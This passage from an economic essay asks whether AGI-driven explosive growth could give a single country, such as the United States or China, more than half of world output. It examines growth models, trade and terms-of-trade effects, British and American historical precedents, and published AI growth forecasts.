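**Construction time.** Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Delays cost more when growth is fast, because money tied up in an unfinished factory could have been growing elsewhere. If buildings came into use two years after the investment, Binder's economy would double every 1.4 years instead of 0.9, again before consumption. Once construction takes longer than the economy's doubling time, even very efficient machines can't speed up growth much.

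Another reader suggested that making enough advanced chips could be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up too little of the economy's capital to matter much, even at pessimistic prices. But he admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail, and his tables group chips with other products, which might hide the problem. The objection is stronger for a single country, which might have no advanced chip factories to expand.

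### Jobs that machines can't do

Even a small amount of work that machines could not do might limit how much the rest of the economy produces. A car factory that gets ten times as many engines can't make more cars unless it also gets more brakes. Similarly, an economy needs many kinds of work, and more of one kind is a poor substitute for another. Economists call the scarce kinds weak links.

Suppose production needs 20 tasks in fixed proportions, with the same number of people working on each. If machines take over 19 of them, everyone can move to the last one. It then has 20 times as many workers, so output can rise twentyfold. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at that task. If machines take over only 10 of the tasks, output can only double before its growth is limited in the same way by the tasks people still do.

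The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the productivity of machines in American industry has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general efficiency combined. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Tasks that stay with people keep improving slowly, and Jones and Tonetti argue that these "weak links" hold back growth.

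The tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model aren't as rigid as in the example, but the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. This means a task's share of spending grows as it becomes relatively scarce. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They called the January 2026 version of the paper very preliminary and warned that its numbers would change.

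Binder thinks weak links matter less than this. He gives the same twentyfold example and expects that engineers would have automated the last tasks by the time output had grown that much, though this is a guess. He also assumes that displaced workers could do the remaining jobs, which would be hard if the jobs needed years of training. Still, a country whose output rose twentyfold while its rivals' barely changed would have outgrown them long before weak links stopped its growth, but this would not happen if only half the tasks were automated.

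Binder and the economists are also measuring different things. Binder forecasts physical output, such as machines and steel, and doesn't convert it into GDP. He accepts that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but points out that a shortage of babysitters doesn't stop anyone from building factories.

Measured GDP could grow more slowly than physical output, however, because GDP weights each product by its price. If machines keep getting cheaper, they count for less, and the services only people can provide count for more. As the Stanford economist Philip Trammell put it on a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation, "real GDP is not a quantity". A country could double its output of machines every year while its GDP grew much more slowly. It might then have most of the world's factories well before it had most of the world's GDP. Binder considers physical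 output a better guide to military power than GDP.

### Would people allow it, and would they want it?

Governments could also forbid or delay automation. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they doubt it would, because countries would have to coordinate for a long time and control many companies. Binder adds that a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them.

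These arguments are about whether the whole world could hold back, but a single country doesn't need an international agreement to slow its own growth. If the leader in AI restricted robots and its rival didn't, the rival could outgrow the world instead. Anyone applying a growth model to the United States or China would have to include that country's own rules on construction, energy and employment.

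Demand could also limit growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so world demand could probably absorb at least three doublings of that output. Americans already have more goods, so they would have enough sooner. The United States would then need exports, an arms race or some other reason to keep building.

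History gives the sceptics some support. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth published in Asterisk, the sceptic points out that earlier transformative technologies didn't cause explosive growth. He accepts that some Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates, but notes that they did so by catching up with richer countries, not through a sudden influx of intelligence. The usual reply is that earlier inventions left most tasks to people and AGI would not. That makes history a weaker guide, but it also means nobody has observed the kind of growth these models predict.

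Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if its machines could do every job and its owners wanted growth above almost everything else. He has good data on what steel mills need, but no comparable data on what AI will be able to do or what governments will permit.

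### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) allows for more of this uncertainty by running its model 1,000 times, with the uncertain numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. It compares two futures for the same economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can do jobs and research by themselves, and firms can make more of them.

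| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median difference is 2.6 points. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but some extreme runs pull this average up. A steady difference of 2.6 points would make Agent World's economy about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and have too little computing power.

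Sytsma's averages are far below Binder's rates, mainly because he doesn't assume that machines do all the work. His runs range from fewer than one AI agent for every ten people to thousands of agents per person. When agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's advantage reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Partial automation brings much smaller gains. The averages therefore combine runs with modestly faster growth and runs with explosive growth.

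The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much of GDP the country invests in computing. Sytsma's range for the number of agents spans a factor of 1,000, and he calls it highly speculative. He is also unsure whether AI researchers would get in one another's way or organise themselves better than people do. Changing the parameter for this by 0.01 can shift the growth difference by nearly a percentage point, and by up to three points in extreme cases. He sets no limit on electricity and assumes the agents are safe and do what people want, both of which favour Agent World.

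The 3.8 points compare two versions of the same economy. They would approximate one country's growth lead over another only if the two were otherwise similar, the leader used agents freely while its rival used AI only as a tool, and the rival gained nothing from the leader's discoveries or exports. China's economy is growing 2.2 points faster than America's this year, so a US advantage of 2.6 points, Sytsma's median, would do little more than offset that difference.

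### What do forecasters expect?

In 2021, Davidson put the probability that AI would cause explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He multiplied a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. He also saw at least a 25% chance that growth would slow so much that, by 2100, the world economy would take about 50 years to double. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, but warned against high confidence in that figure. These are forecasts of world growth over many decades, so they can't show whether any country would be ahead during explosive growth.

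Forecasts of AI's effect on growth are often much lower. Sytsma cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who has suggested that AGI could bring growth of about 5% a year. Binder objects that low estimates like Acemoglu's assume AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level for ten years. On another podcast from Epoch AI, staff discussed growth of 10% a year, a third of the threshold for explosive growth, and expected economists to call them insane.

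So far, AI has greatly changed some kinds of work, but overall growth has not visibly jumped. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to solve long-standing mathematics problems. He also says current systems are not close to AGI, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. The IMF's growth forecasts for 2026 are ordinary by the past century's standards.

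The sceptics predicted ordinary growth, but Binder would also expect it until machines can do nearly all the work. A change may appear elsewhere before it appears in national GDP. In Binder's model of the transition, output of machinery and metals doubles within months of full automation, while energy production takes years to double.

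## How does trade affect the leader's share?

The growth models described so far leave out trade between countries, which changes the forecast in two ways. First, if larger economies grow faster, growth may depend on the combined size of all the countries that trade together, so a leader that doesn't trade would be competing with the combined economy of all the others. Second, a country that sells far more than before has to accept a lower price for each item, so its share of world income rises more slowly than its production.

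### Why a lone leader needs more than half

Davidson raises trade as the first objection to his own argument. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, each can use what the other produces, so they grow as one combined economy. Bigger trading blocs then grow faster, whichever countries belong to them. He imagines that every country gets AGI at the same time and that the United States, with about 25% of world output, tries to grow without trading. The other countries, with 75%, trade among themselves and outgrow it.

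His growth equation, in which an economy's growth rate is k times its output, gives the exact condition. A leader with a share s of world output grows at a rate proportional to s, and a bloc of everyone else at a rate proportional to 1 − s. The leader grows faster only if

s > 1 − s, or s > ½

Suppose world output is 100 and k is 0.0003, so that a world that trades freely initially grows at 3% a year. If the United States, which produces 25, stops trading with the other countries, its growth starts at 0.75% a year and theirs at 2.25%. After 40 years the others produce 750 and the United States 36, less than 5% of the total.

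A leader with just over half of world output gains very little share at first. Under the same equation, a leader that starts with 60% has to grow its output 16-fold to reach 90% of the world's, and one that starts with 51% has to grow nearly 200-fold. A bare majority therefore helps only if growth can keep accelerating until output is many times larger.

The threshold of one half assumes that all the other countries trade as one bloc. If they split into several blocs that don't trade with one another, the leader only has to be larger than the largest of them. The threshold also assumes that everyone has the same technology. If AGI made the leader's k twice as high as its rivals', a third of world output would be enough, and if it were three times as high, a quarter would be, which is roughly the American share of world output today at market exchange rates. But the advantage would have to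 last, because the threshold returns to one half as soon as rivals have the same technology.

In a footnote, Davidson doubts that a leader with 25% of world output could use trade to get above half by making a separate deal with each of the other countries. If talks failed, the others would keep trading without it and its share would shrink towards nothing, so it could not demand much. He thinks the natural deal would split the gains so that every country kept its share, and he notes that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output. A leader that already had more than half could outgrow the others without trade, so in theory it could refuse any trade that threatened its lead.

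But ending trade would also shrink the leader's own output. In the example above, a leader with a 60% share would produce 150 after 20 years if it kept trading but 94 if it stopped, a loss of more than a third. The others would produce 53 instead of 100, so the leader's share would rise from 60% to 64%. If growth were ten times as fast, this would take two years instead of 20. Davidson thinks a country that accepted this loss might still end up richer in the long run if world output reached a ceiling and it held a larger share by then, unless the loss of trade had also lowered the ceiling.

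### What if the leader can't make everything?

The equation treats output as a single good, so a country that stops trading can always turn what it makes into more growth. But an economy needs roads, robots, solar panels and thousands of other things, and no country makes all of them. Davidson gives the example of advanced chips, which are made in many steps in different countries. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover everything learned by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

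*Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026) gives a rough idea of how widely the relevant industries are spread. It covers 103 traded goods that help countries build or run AI, whose exports totalled $2.82 trillion in 2023. A country specialises in a good if that good makes up a larger part of its exports than of the world's. Even China specialises in only 66 of the 103, and Japan in 64. Together, the goods make up a somewhat smaller part of American exports than of world exports. These figures can't show what a country could make for its own use if it had to, and many of the goods have uses besides AI.

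Building AI has so far made the United States trade more. *The Future of AI and Trade* (2026), a newspaper column, cites McKinsey Global Institute research showing that American AI-related trade rose by two-thirds in 2025. The United States accounted for about half of the world's new data-centre capacity that year.

Davidson is not convinced that dependence on trade would stop a leader. He suggests three things that a leader with more than half of world output could do:

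- **Accept the loss.** If trade stopped suddenly, every country's output might fall to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what was left. Once output doubled every year, or even every week, it would soon recover.
- **Decouple gradually.** The leader could replace its imports over time, so that its output kept rising but more slowly than it would have with trade. He finds this especially plausible.
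- **Bargain.** Since the leader could survive without trade, it might negotiate terms that spared everyone the loss and still let it outgrow the others.

The argument for accepting the loss depends on both sides losing the same proportion. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output and the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would end up level. A leader that started with 70% would still have about 61% of world output. Davidson doesn't estimate who would lose more. The others would lose the leader's AI services, which would hurt them badly if they had no AGI of their own. The leader could keep using its existing chips, but without new lithography machines it would struggle to expand its AI workforce.

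The later the leader stops trading, the sooner it recovers, because its economy will be growing faster. An economy that doubles every week makes up a threefold loss of output in 11 days, while one that doubles every year takes 19 months. But in Binder's model of the transition to full automation, the American economy grows by only about 17% a year over the first four years. At that rate, recovery would take seven years. A leader with an advantage of a year or two in AGI would therefore have to cut trade while growth was still slow, and its rivals would have AGI long before its output recovered. If it waited until it was growing fast enough to recover quickly, its technological advantage would probably be gone, and it would have to rely on its size alone.

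Gradual decoupling avoids the sudden loss but also uses up the lead, because a complete chip industry would probably take much longer to build than an ordinary factory, unless AGI greatly sped up the work. Meanwhile, the leader would have to keep trading with the countries it hoped to outgrow, and they could learn from what it sold them. So this option suits a country that is many years ahead, or one that would keep producing more than half of world output even after its rivals had AGI.

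A short lead also makes bargaining harder, since other governments would know how much the leader had to lose by walking away. Even a small economy can have a lot of leverage if it makes something nobody else can. The Netherlands could threaten to stop selling lithography machines, just as the United States could threaten to stop selling AI services.

Davidson's reply is therefore strongest for a leader that produces well over half of world output, and weak for one that has just passed half and is only months ahead. It is also stronger for a bloc than for a single country. An alliance that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would contain most of the advanced chip supply chain, but would still have to replace what it buys from China.

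### Would a winning bloc stay together?

A bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for some of its members to do the same to the others. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them trade only among themselves, they can outgrow the other 49. Afterwards, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who anticipated this might prefer a rule that no group outgrows the rest. Similarly, countries might refuse to leave outsiders behind because they feared being next.

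He gives four reasons why this might not stop them. They might take the risk, as people who stage a coup do, even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and smaller groups within it might lack an equally strong cause of their own. The members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. And if the leader were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

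Davidson finds the arguments from ideology and government power especially compelling. The argument from government power seems strong, but it applies only to a single country, and a single country is less likely than a bloc to have more than half of world output. Ideology is less dependable. A reader commenting on the essay urged caution about contrasting the United States with authoritarian countries, given some of the Trump administration's statements and actions. Allies who shared that worry would have less reason to trust that a common ideology would protect them.

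The objection may matter more before the bloc forms than after it has won. The 49 excluded people need to win over only two of the 51 to have a majority themselves, so they have good reason to offer those two a better deal. Countries left out of the bloc could do the same. If the advanced economies stand in for the United States and its allies, the United States has about 43% of the bloc's output at market exchange rates. It would need to grow by only about a third relative to its allies to have more than half, and could then leave them behind as well. The allies would therefore have good reason to ask for guarantees before cutting themselves off from China, and a bloc with only a little more than half of world output would lose its majority if many of them left.

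### Why selling more earns less per item

Davidson's essay doesn't discuss what happens to the leader's prices. If a country makes ten times as many robots, it has to cut the price to find buyers for them all. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to its imports. In *The World Income Distribution*, Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) built a model of growth around changes in that ratio.

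In their model each country makes its own set of products, and the rest of the world buys more of them only if they get cheaper. How much cheaper depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. For given technology and a fixed set of products, a country that multiplies its production by Q while the others stand still multiplies its income, relative to theirs, by

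Q^(1 − 1/ε)

Acemoglu and Ventura estimate ε at about 2.6, which makes the exponent about 0.62. Suppose the leader starts with 25% of world output and increases its production tenfold while no other country grows. The price of its goods falls to 41% of its original level relative to other countries' goods. Selling ten times as much at 41% of the price brings in 4.1 times as much income. The leader began with one unit of income for every three the others had, and it now has 4.1 for every three, or 58% of the total. The table gives the results for other increases.

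| Leader's production (start = 1) | Relative price of its goods | Share of world output at the original prices | Share of world income at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 77% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 97% | 85% |

The result is sensitive to the elasticity. Estimates for single industries mostly lie between 2 and 10. The tenfold increase would give the leader 51% of world income at an elasticity of 2 and 73% at an elasticity of 10.

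Lower export prices can also slow growth. A country needs some imported parts to build new machines, and when its exports get cheaper, the output of each machine buys fewer of those parts. The return on investment falls, so investment slows. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, this continues until every country grows at the same rate, even with only a small amount of trade. A country that saves more than the others ends up richer by a fixed multiple. Without trade, it would pull ahead forever, as in the models with fixed technology discussed earlier.

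The fall in prices would reduce the leader's measured share straight away, but it would probably do little to stop the leader from expanding. With imported and other traded parts making up 30% of the cost of new machines, the return on investment in the tenfold example falls by only about 15%. Countries in the model close about 1.1% of the gap to their long-run position each year, so closing half of it takes around 60 years, whereas the forecasts for AGI cover a decade or two. The model also leaves out research that speeds up as an economy grows, which could easily outweigh this drag on growth.

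### How good is the evidence, and when would the effect fail?

The evidence for falling prices is mixed. Across 79 countries between 1965 and 1985, Acemoglu and Ventura found no relationship between growth and changes in the terms of trade. They argue that building more factories lowers export prices, while better technology raises them by letting a country make a wider range of products, and that these effects offset each other. To isolate the effect of factories, they used the growth predicted by a country's income in 1965, because countries that start below their long-run income level tend to reach it by investing. Each extra percentage point of this growth was associated with a fall of about 0.6 points in the terms of trade.

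The standard error of that estimate is 0.27, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Without the five oil exporters in the sample, the estimate is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Acemoglu and Ventura call the evidence preliminary and urge caution.

*The Variety and Quality of a Nation's Trade* (Hummels and Klenow, 2002) is more critical of this type of model. It finds that richer countries export more units at higher prices, and concludes that models in which each country has a fixed set of products "wrongly predict" that greater output will worsen the terms of trade. But the paper compares rich countries with poor ones, and rich countries also have better technology, so its findings don't rule out a fall in prices when a country makes more of the same things.

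Acemoglu and Ventura point out that the effect disappears if a country's range of products grows in proportion to its income, because the country then doesn't have to sell more of any one product. Binder's main estimates leave out new technology, so the leader in them makes many times more of familiar things such as steel, machinery and robots, and its prices could fall a long way. Davidson expects a leader to invent new products as well. Buyers might pay high prices for those, at least until other countries learned to make them.

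The effect also disappears if foreign goods are perfect substitutes for the leader's own. In that case, a small country can sell as much as it likes at the world price. But a country that made most of the world's robots would lower the price of robots, both for itself and for its competitors. Countries that sold something scarcer, such as copper, would gain at the expense of all the robot makers.

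Lower export prices don't slow the growth of a country that can make everything itself, because it doesn't need exports to pay for imports. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, when countries are self-sufficient, very small differences in saving or technology lead to arbitrarily large differences in income. A leader might therefore want to be self-sufficient even if no rival threatened to cut off its supplies.

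### Who gains when the leader's goods get cheap?

Part of the gain from the leader's growth goes to its customers abroad. In the tenfold example, the rest of the world produces no more than before but can consume and invest about 11% more, because the goods it imports from the leader are much cheaper. The leader can consume and invest about 8.5 times as much as before. Its income at current prices rises far less than that, but most of what it buys is made at home, where prices have also fallen.

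*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds the same kind of leakage in a model of 76 trading economies. It studies ordinary AI over the next ten years, which in the central scenario adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person. Higher productivity lowers prices, which benefits importers. In some Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries, up to half of the total benefit from AI originates abroad.

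They also consider a country that does not adopt AI while all the others do. Its imports would get cheaper, but its exports would have to compete with cheaper foreign ones, so it might not end up much better off. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models countries that hand over tasks to foreign AI agents. In some of its cases a country's income falls while its consumption rises, and in others both fall. A rival's share of world income could therefore fall even though it can buy more than before, so a falling share is a poor measure of how badly the rival is doing.

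### When share and capacity part

Falling export prices make a leader's share of world GDP smaller than its share of physical output. With ten times its original production, the leader in the example has 58% of world income, but at the original prices it produces more than three times as much as all other countries combined. With a hundred times its original production, it has 85% of world income and produces 33 times as much as all other countries combined, again at the original prices.

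The two measures are easy to confuse in forecasts. Economists usually adjust growth rates for price changes, so applying 30% growth to the leader's current GDP for ten years gives something closer to its production at today's prices. If GDP were then measured at market exchange rates, the leader's share would be smaller than this estimate suggests. At purchasing power parity, it would probably be closer to the leader's share of production.

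The right measure of the leader's share depends on what the leader wants to do. Davidson's condition of more than half concerns how much an economy can reinvest in growth. For a country that builds its own machines, physical production is the better measure, and the country might pass the threshold well before its share of world income reached 50%. If the leader needs foreign ore or lithography machines, it has to pay for them out of its income at current prices, and if its exports are cheap, it can buy less than its physical production would suggest.

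Physical production can mislead too, by overstating the leader's capability. The price of robots would fall because the leader had so many that another one was worth little, perhaps because copper was scarce or there was little left for robots to do. A hundred times as many robots would not make the leader a hundred times as capable, and the low price would partly reflect that.

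## Could one country reach half of world output?

A country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow a world that trades without it, and no country is close. Davidson thinks a lead in AGI could get one there. He writes in his essay for Forethought that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. He gives this comparison only one sentence and two footnotes, but it is his only historical evidence that a single country could pass half.

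### Britain's eightfold rise

Davidson's footnotes put Britain at 1% of world GDP in 1500 and 8% in 1900. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output for most of the world over two thousand years, and Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) gives these shares at purchasing power parity (PPP):

| Year | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 24.9% |
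| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 22.3% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 32.9% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 27.3% | 4.5% |
| 1973 | 4.2% | 22.1% | 4.6% |
| 2001 | 3.2% | 21.4% | 12.3% |

Maddison has no figure for 1900, but in his data Britain's share of world output rose almost exactly eightfold from 1500 to 1870, which is consistent with Davidson's number. However, Davidson's period starts too early, because Britain did not start to industrialise until the second half of the eighteenth century. Its share had already grown two and a half times by 1700, and it grew only about threefold from then until 1870.

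Although Britain's share of world output peaked at about 9%, Davidson uses its example to predict an American share of about 70%. The United States produces about one unit of output for every three that other countries produce. If its economy grew eightfold relative to theirs, the ratio would become eight to three, and the American share would be 8/11, or 73%. Davidson multiplies the ratio instead of the share because eight times 25% would be 200%, which is impossible.

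Davidson is right to multiply the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's, rather than its share of world output. The two methods give nearly the same answer for a country as small as Britain. But he applies a British gain measured at PPP to an American share measured at market exchange rates. At PPP, the United States has about 14% of world output, and an eightfold gain in the ratio would take it to 57%. He also calculates that China would go from 20% to two thirds. That starting share fits PPP, since China has only 17% at market rates.

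The start date matters even more than the exchange rate. The table below takes how much Britain outgrew the rest of the world in each of three periods and applies it to today's economies.

| Period of British growth | Gain on the rest of the world | US, from 25% (market rates) | US, from 14% (PPP) | China, from 20% (PPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.6-fold | 74% | 58% | 68% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3-fold | 53% | 35% | 45% |
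| 1820–1870 | 1.8-fold | 37% | 23% | 31% |

With a start date of 1700, which is still generous for the Industrial Revolution, the United States barely passes half of world output at market exchange rates and falls well short at purchasing power parity (PPP). China also falls short.

The early figures are also the least reliable. Maddison warns that estimates for the centuries before 1820 involve more conjecture, and he disagrees with several historians about how rich Asia was compared with Europe. A different estimate for England under Henry VII could change the eightfold figure considerably. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023) continues Maddison's work.

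About half of Britain's gain came from population growth. Between 1500 and 1870, its share of world population rose 2.7-fold, while its income per person rose 2.9-fold relative to the world average. Britain may still be a reasonable precedent for Davidson's argument, because its workforce grew faster than the rest of the world's, and he expects AGI to let a country add workers by building them.

The difference in scale is a stronger objection to the comparison with Britain. Britain did not have the largest economy in any of Maddison's benchmark years. In 1870, when Britain's industrial lead was near its height, China's economy was almost twice as large as Britain's, and even Britain and India together produced only 21% of world output. Britain could buy food and cotton from countries whose combined output was ten times its own. If the United States produced 73% of world output, it would be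 buying from countries whose combined output was less than half its own.

Britain's eightfold gain was also very slow. It took 370 years, which means Britain grew about 0.6% a year faster than everyone else. To make the same gain in ten years while other countries grew at 3%, the United States would have to grow at about 27% a year. The British case shows that a new technology can greatly change a country's relative size, but it is not evidence that a country could grow that fast, so the forecast has to depend on the growth models.

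### America's peak and China's return

The United States is the better precedent for a large country. It produced less than 2% of world output in 1820 and 27% in 1950. Its share was probably higher in 1945, before Europe and Japan had rebuilt, but Maddison gives no world total between 1913 and 1950.

The American share of world output rose fifteenfold in 130 years, a much larger and faster rise than Britain's. Roughly two thirds of the rise came from population growth, as immigrants and their descendants settled the country. The American share of world population rose sixfold, while income per person rose 2.4-fold relative to the world average. If AGI works like a very large wave of immigration, this is probably the closest historical parallel.

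Even so, the American share of world output stopped rising far below half. Between 1950 and 1973 the American economy still grew 3.9% a year, but the world economy grew 4.9% and Japan's grew 9.3%, so the American share fell to 22%.

China's rise has been faster than either. Its share of world output was 4.6% in 1973, a few years before its market reforms, and reached 12.3% by 2001. It is about 20% today at PPP, although that figure uses different prices and isn't strictly comparable. China's share of world population fell slightly between 1973 and 2001, so all of its gain in that period came from higher income per person.

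Between 1973 and 2001, China's output grew almost 4% a year relative to the rest of the world's. On the same measure, the United States grew about 2.3% a year between 1820 and 1950, and Britain 0.7% between 1700 and 1870. China, the fastest of the three, was catching up with richer countries. Catch-up growth gets harder as the gap narrows, so China's rate is a poor guide to what a leader could do.

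If the United States gained on other countries as quickly as China did, it would need almost 30 years to reach half of world output at market exchange rates, and almost 50 at purchasing power parity. If it started with 25% of world output and other countries grew at 3% a year, it would have to grow at about 15% a year to reach half in ten years, or 9% a year to reach half in twenty.

No country had more than a third of world output in any of Maddison's benchmark years, so one with half would be unprecedented. India in AD 1 and China in 1820 came closest, each with 33%, because their populations were so large.

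### What ordinary AI could do

Most economic forecasts of AI's effect on GDP do not consider AGI. The Council of Economic Advisers lists several of these forecasts in its report on whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence. The report ends with a chapter on the president's AI policies, but its growth estimates come from outside researchers.

Five of the studies estimate gains for the United States alone. Acemoglu estimates small gains, based on which tasks AI could help with and how much time it might save. The Penn Wharton Budget Model and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics also estimate small gains. The 2022 paper *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* by Cristian Alonso and colleagues gives a wide range. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimate the largest gains, in versions of their model where AI affects every sector at least somewhat.

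The last column converts these gains into a share of world output, under the extreme assumption that AI adds nothing to output anywhere else.

| Study | Gain in US GDP | Time | US share, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 25.2–25.3% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% | 10 years | 25.3% |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 years | 25.3–25.7% |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | 25.9–28.5% |
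| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 years | 28.6–32.6% |

Even under the largest estimate, the United States would produce less than a third of world output. To reach half, its output would have to grow by 200% while other countries' output did not grow. Measured at purchasing power parity, a 45% gain would raise its share from 14% to 19%.

The shift would be smaller if other countries also gained. For example, if AI added 45% to American output and 22.5% to everyone else's, the American share would rise to 28%.

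Alonso and colleagues' range depends on which workers AI replaces. If it mainly replaces unskilled workers, the United States gets the larger gain. But in that case rich countries in general pull ahead of poor ones, so Germany and Japan would benefit too. The advanced economies have about 60% of world output at market rates. If they all gained 19.5% and the rest of the world gained nothing, their combined share would rise to 64%, and the American share would be about 27%.

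Other forecasts imply shifts of a similar size. If the United States got the highest of Filippucci and colleagues' growth gains for ten years and every other country got the lowest, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to just under 27%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade. If other countries gained nothing, the American share would reach about 28%.

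China is mostly missing from this literature. Every estimate that the Council of Economic Advisers lists is for either the United States or the world. Goldman Sachs expects a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years, and the accounting firm PwC expects between 1% and 15%, but these world totals don't show how the gains would be divided among countries.

The Council argues that the lowest estimates have already proved too low, because AI investment alone raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This isn't a strong argument. Spending on data centres adds to GDP while companies are building them, but Acemoglu and the others are estimating the lasting gain from using AI, which could be small even if the investment is large.

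A better reason to set these studies aside is that they all assume AI can replace only part of human labour, while Davidson is asking about AI that can replace all of it. The studies are good evidence that AI as a tool won't give any country half of world output, but they provide very little evidence about AGI.

### What full automation would have to do

Binder's model of the transition to full automation gives a rough idea of how long a country would need to reach half of world output. In his faster case, the American economy, measured by its energy production, quadruples in 6.6 years. If the rest of the world grew at 3% a year over that period, the United States would go from 25% of world output to about 52%. If we instead start from its 14% share at purchasing power parity, it would reach only 35%.

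These are shares of production at today's prices. If export prices fell as Acemoglu and Ventura estimate, the United States would have about 41% of world income when it had 52% of production.

A country could pass half of world output within a decade if it automated everything and no other country did so for most of that time. If rivals automated two years later, they would begin the same growth before the leader's output had doubled once. Davidson seems to recognise this, since he thinks the leading country is especially likely to pass half if it prevents others from developing AI near the frontier.

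### The case for the United States

The United States leads in computing power and private investment. The Council of Economic Advisers cites Epoch AI data that put 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States in May 2025. That share comes from a sample covering only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the true figure could be quite different. American developers built 154 of the 331 large AI systems that existed in 2024.

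Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, about twelve times the $9 billion they put into Chinese ones. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the Chinese state also invests heavily. The Council gives an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding this to the Chinese total reduces the American lead to less than two to one, although the comparison mixes figures from different years and leaves out American public spending.

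If machines did all the work and computing power were the only thing in short supply, each country's share of output might move towards its share of computing power. The United States' share would then rise towards well over half. The world would come closest to this case if AGI could do only intellectual work, because a country could put millions of AI researchers and managers to work without building robots. But these AIs would soon need factories to direct, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States.

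The computing lead also depends on foreign suppliers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips. TSMC has committed $165 billion to building up to six factories in Arizona, but the United States is still forecast to make only about 28% of leading-edge chips by 2032. American chip designers also need rare earths and other minerals from China, which has used export controls as leverage.

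Some of the benefits of American AI also go to other countries. The United States ranked 24th in the share of its people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. RAND researchers found that American systems received 93% of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025, and the Council of Economic Advisers reports that only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States. Most of what foreign users produce counts towards their own countries' GDP.

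American voters might also slow their country's rise towards half of world output. Protests against data centres have spread, and some state governments have resisted new construction. American firms are increasingly looking for sites overseas, where their data centres add to other countries' GDP.

The biggest weakness of the American case is that the US lead is short. Microsoft, which the Council cites, found that seven countries had models among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and that the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. In Binder's faster case, a country would need more than six years of full automation to reach half of world output, even measured at market exchange rates.

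### The case for China

Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if building superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. China is better placed than the United States to build things. It generates twice as much electricity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and half of the growth in its supply comes from clean sources such as wind and solar. It also dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, and its exporters specialise in more kinds of AI-related goods than any other country's.

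Manufacturing capacity matters more the further automation goes, because most investment in Binder's self-copying economy goes into buildings, machinery and metals. A country with many steel mills and machine-tool makers would start closer to that economy than one with many data centres. China could reach AGI a year or two after the leader and still expand its physical production faster, provided it could get AI good enough to run the factories.

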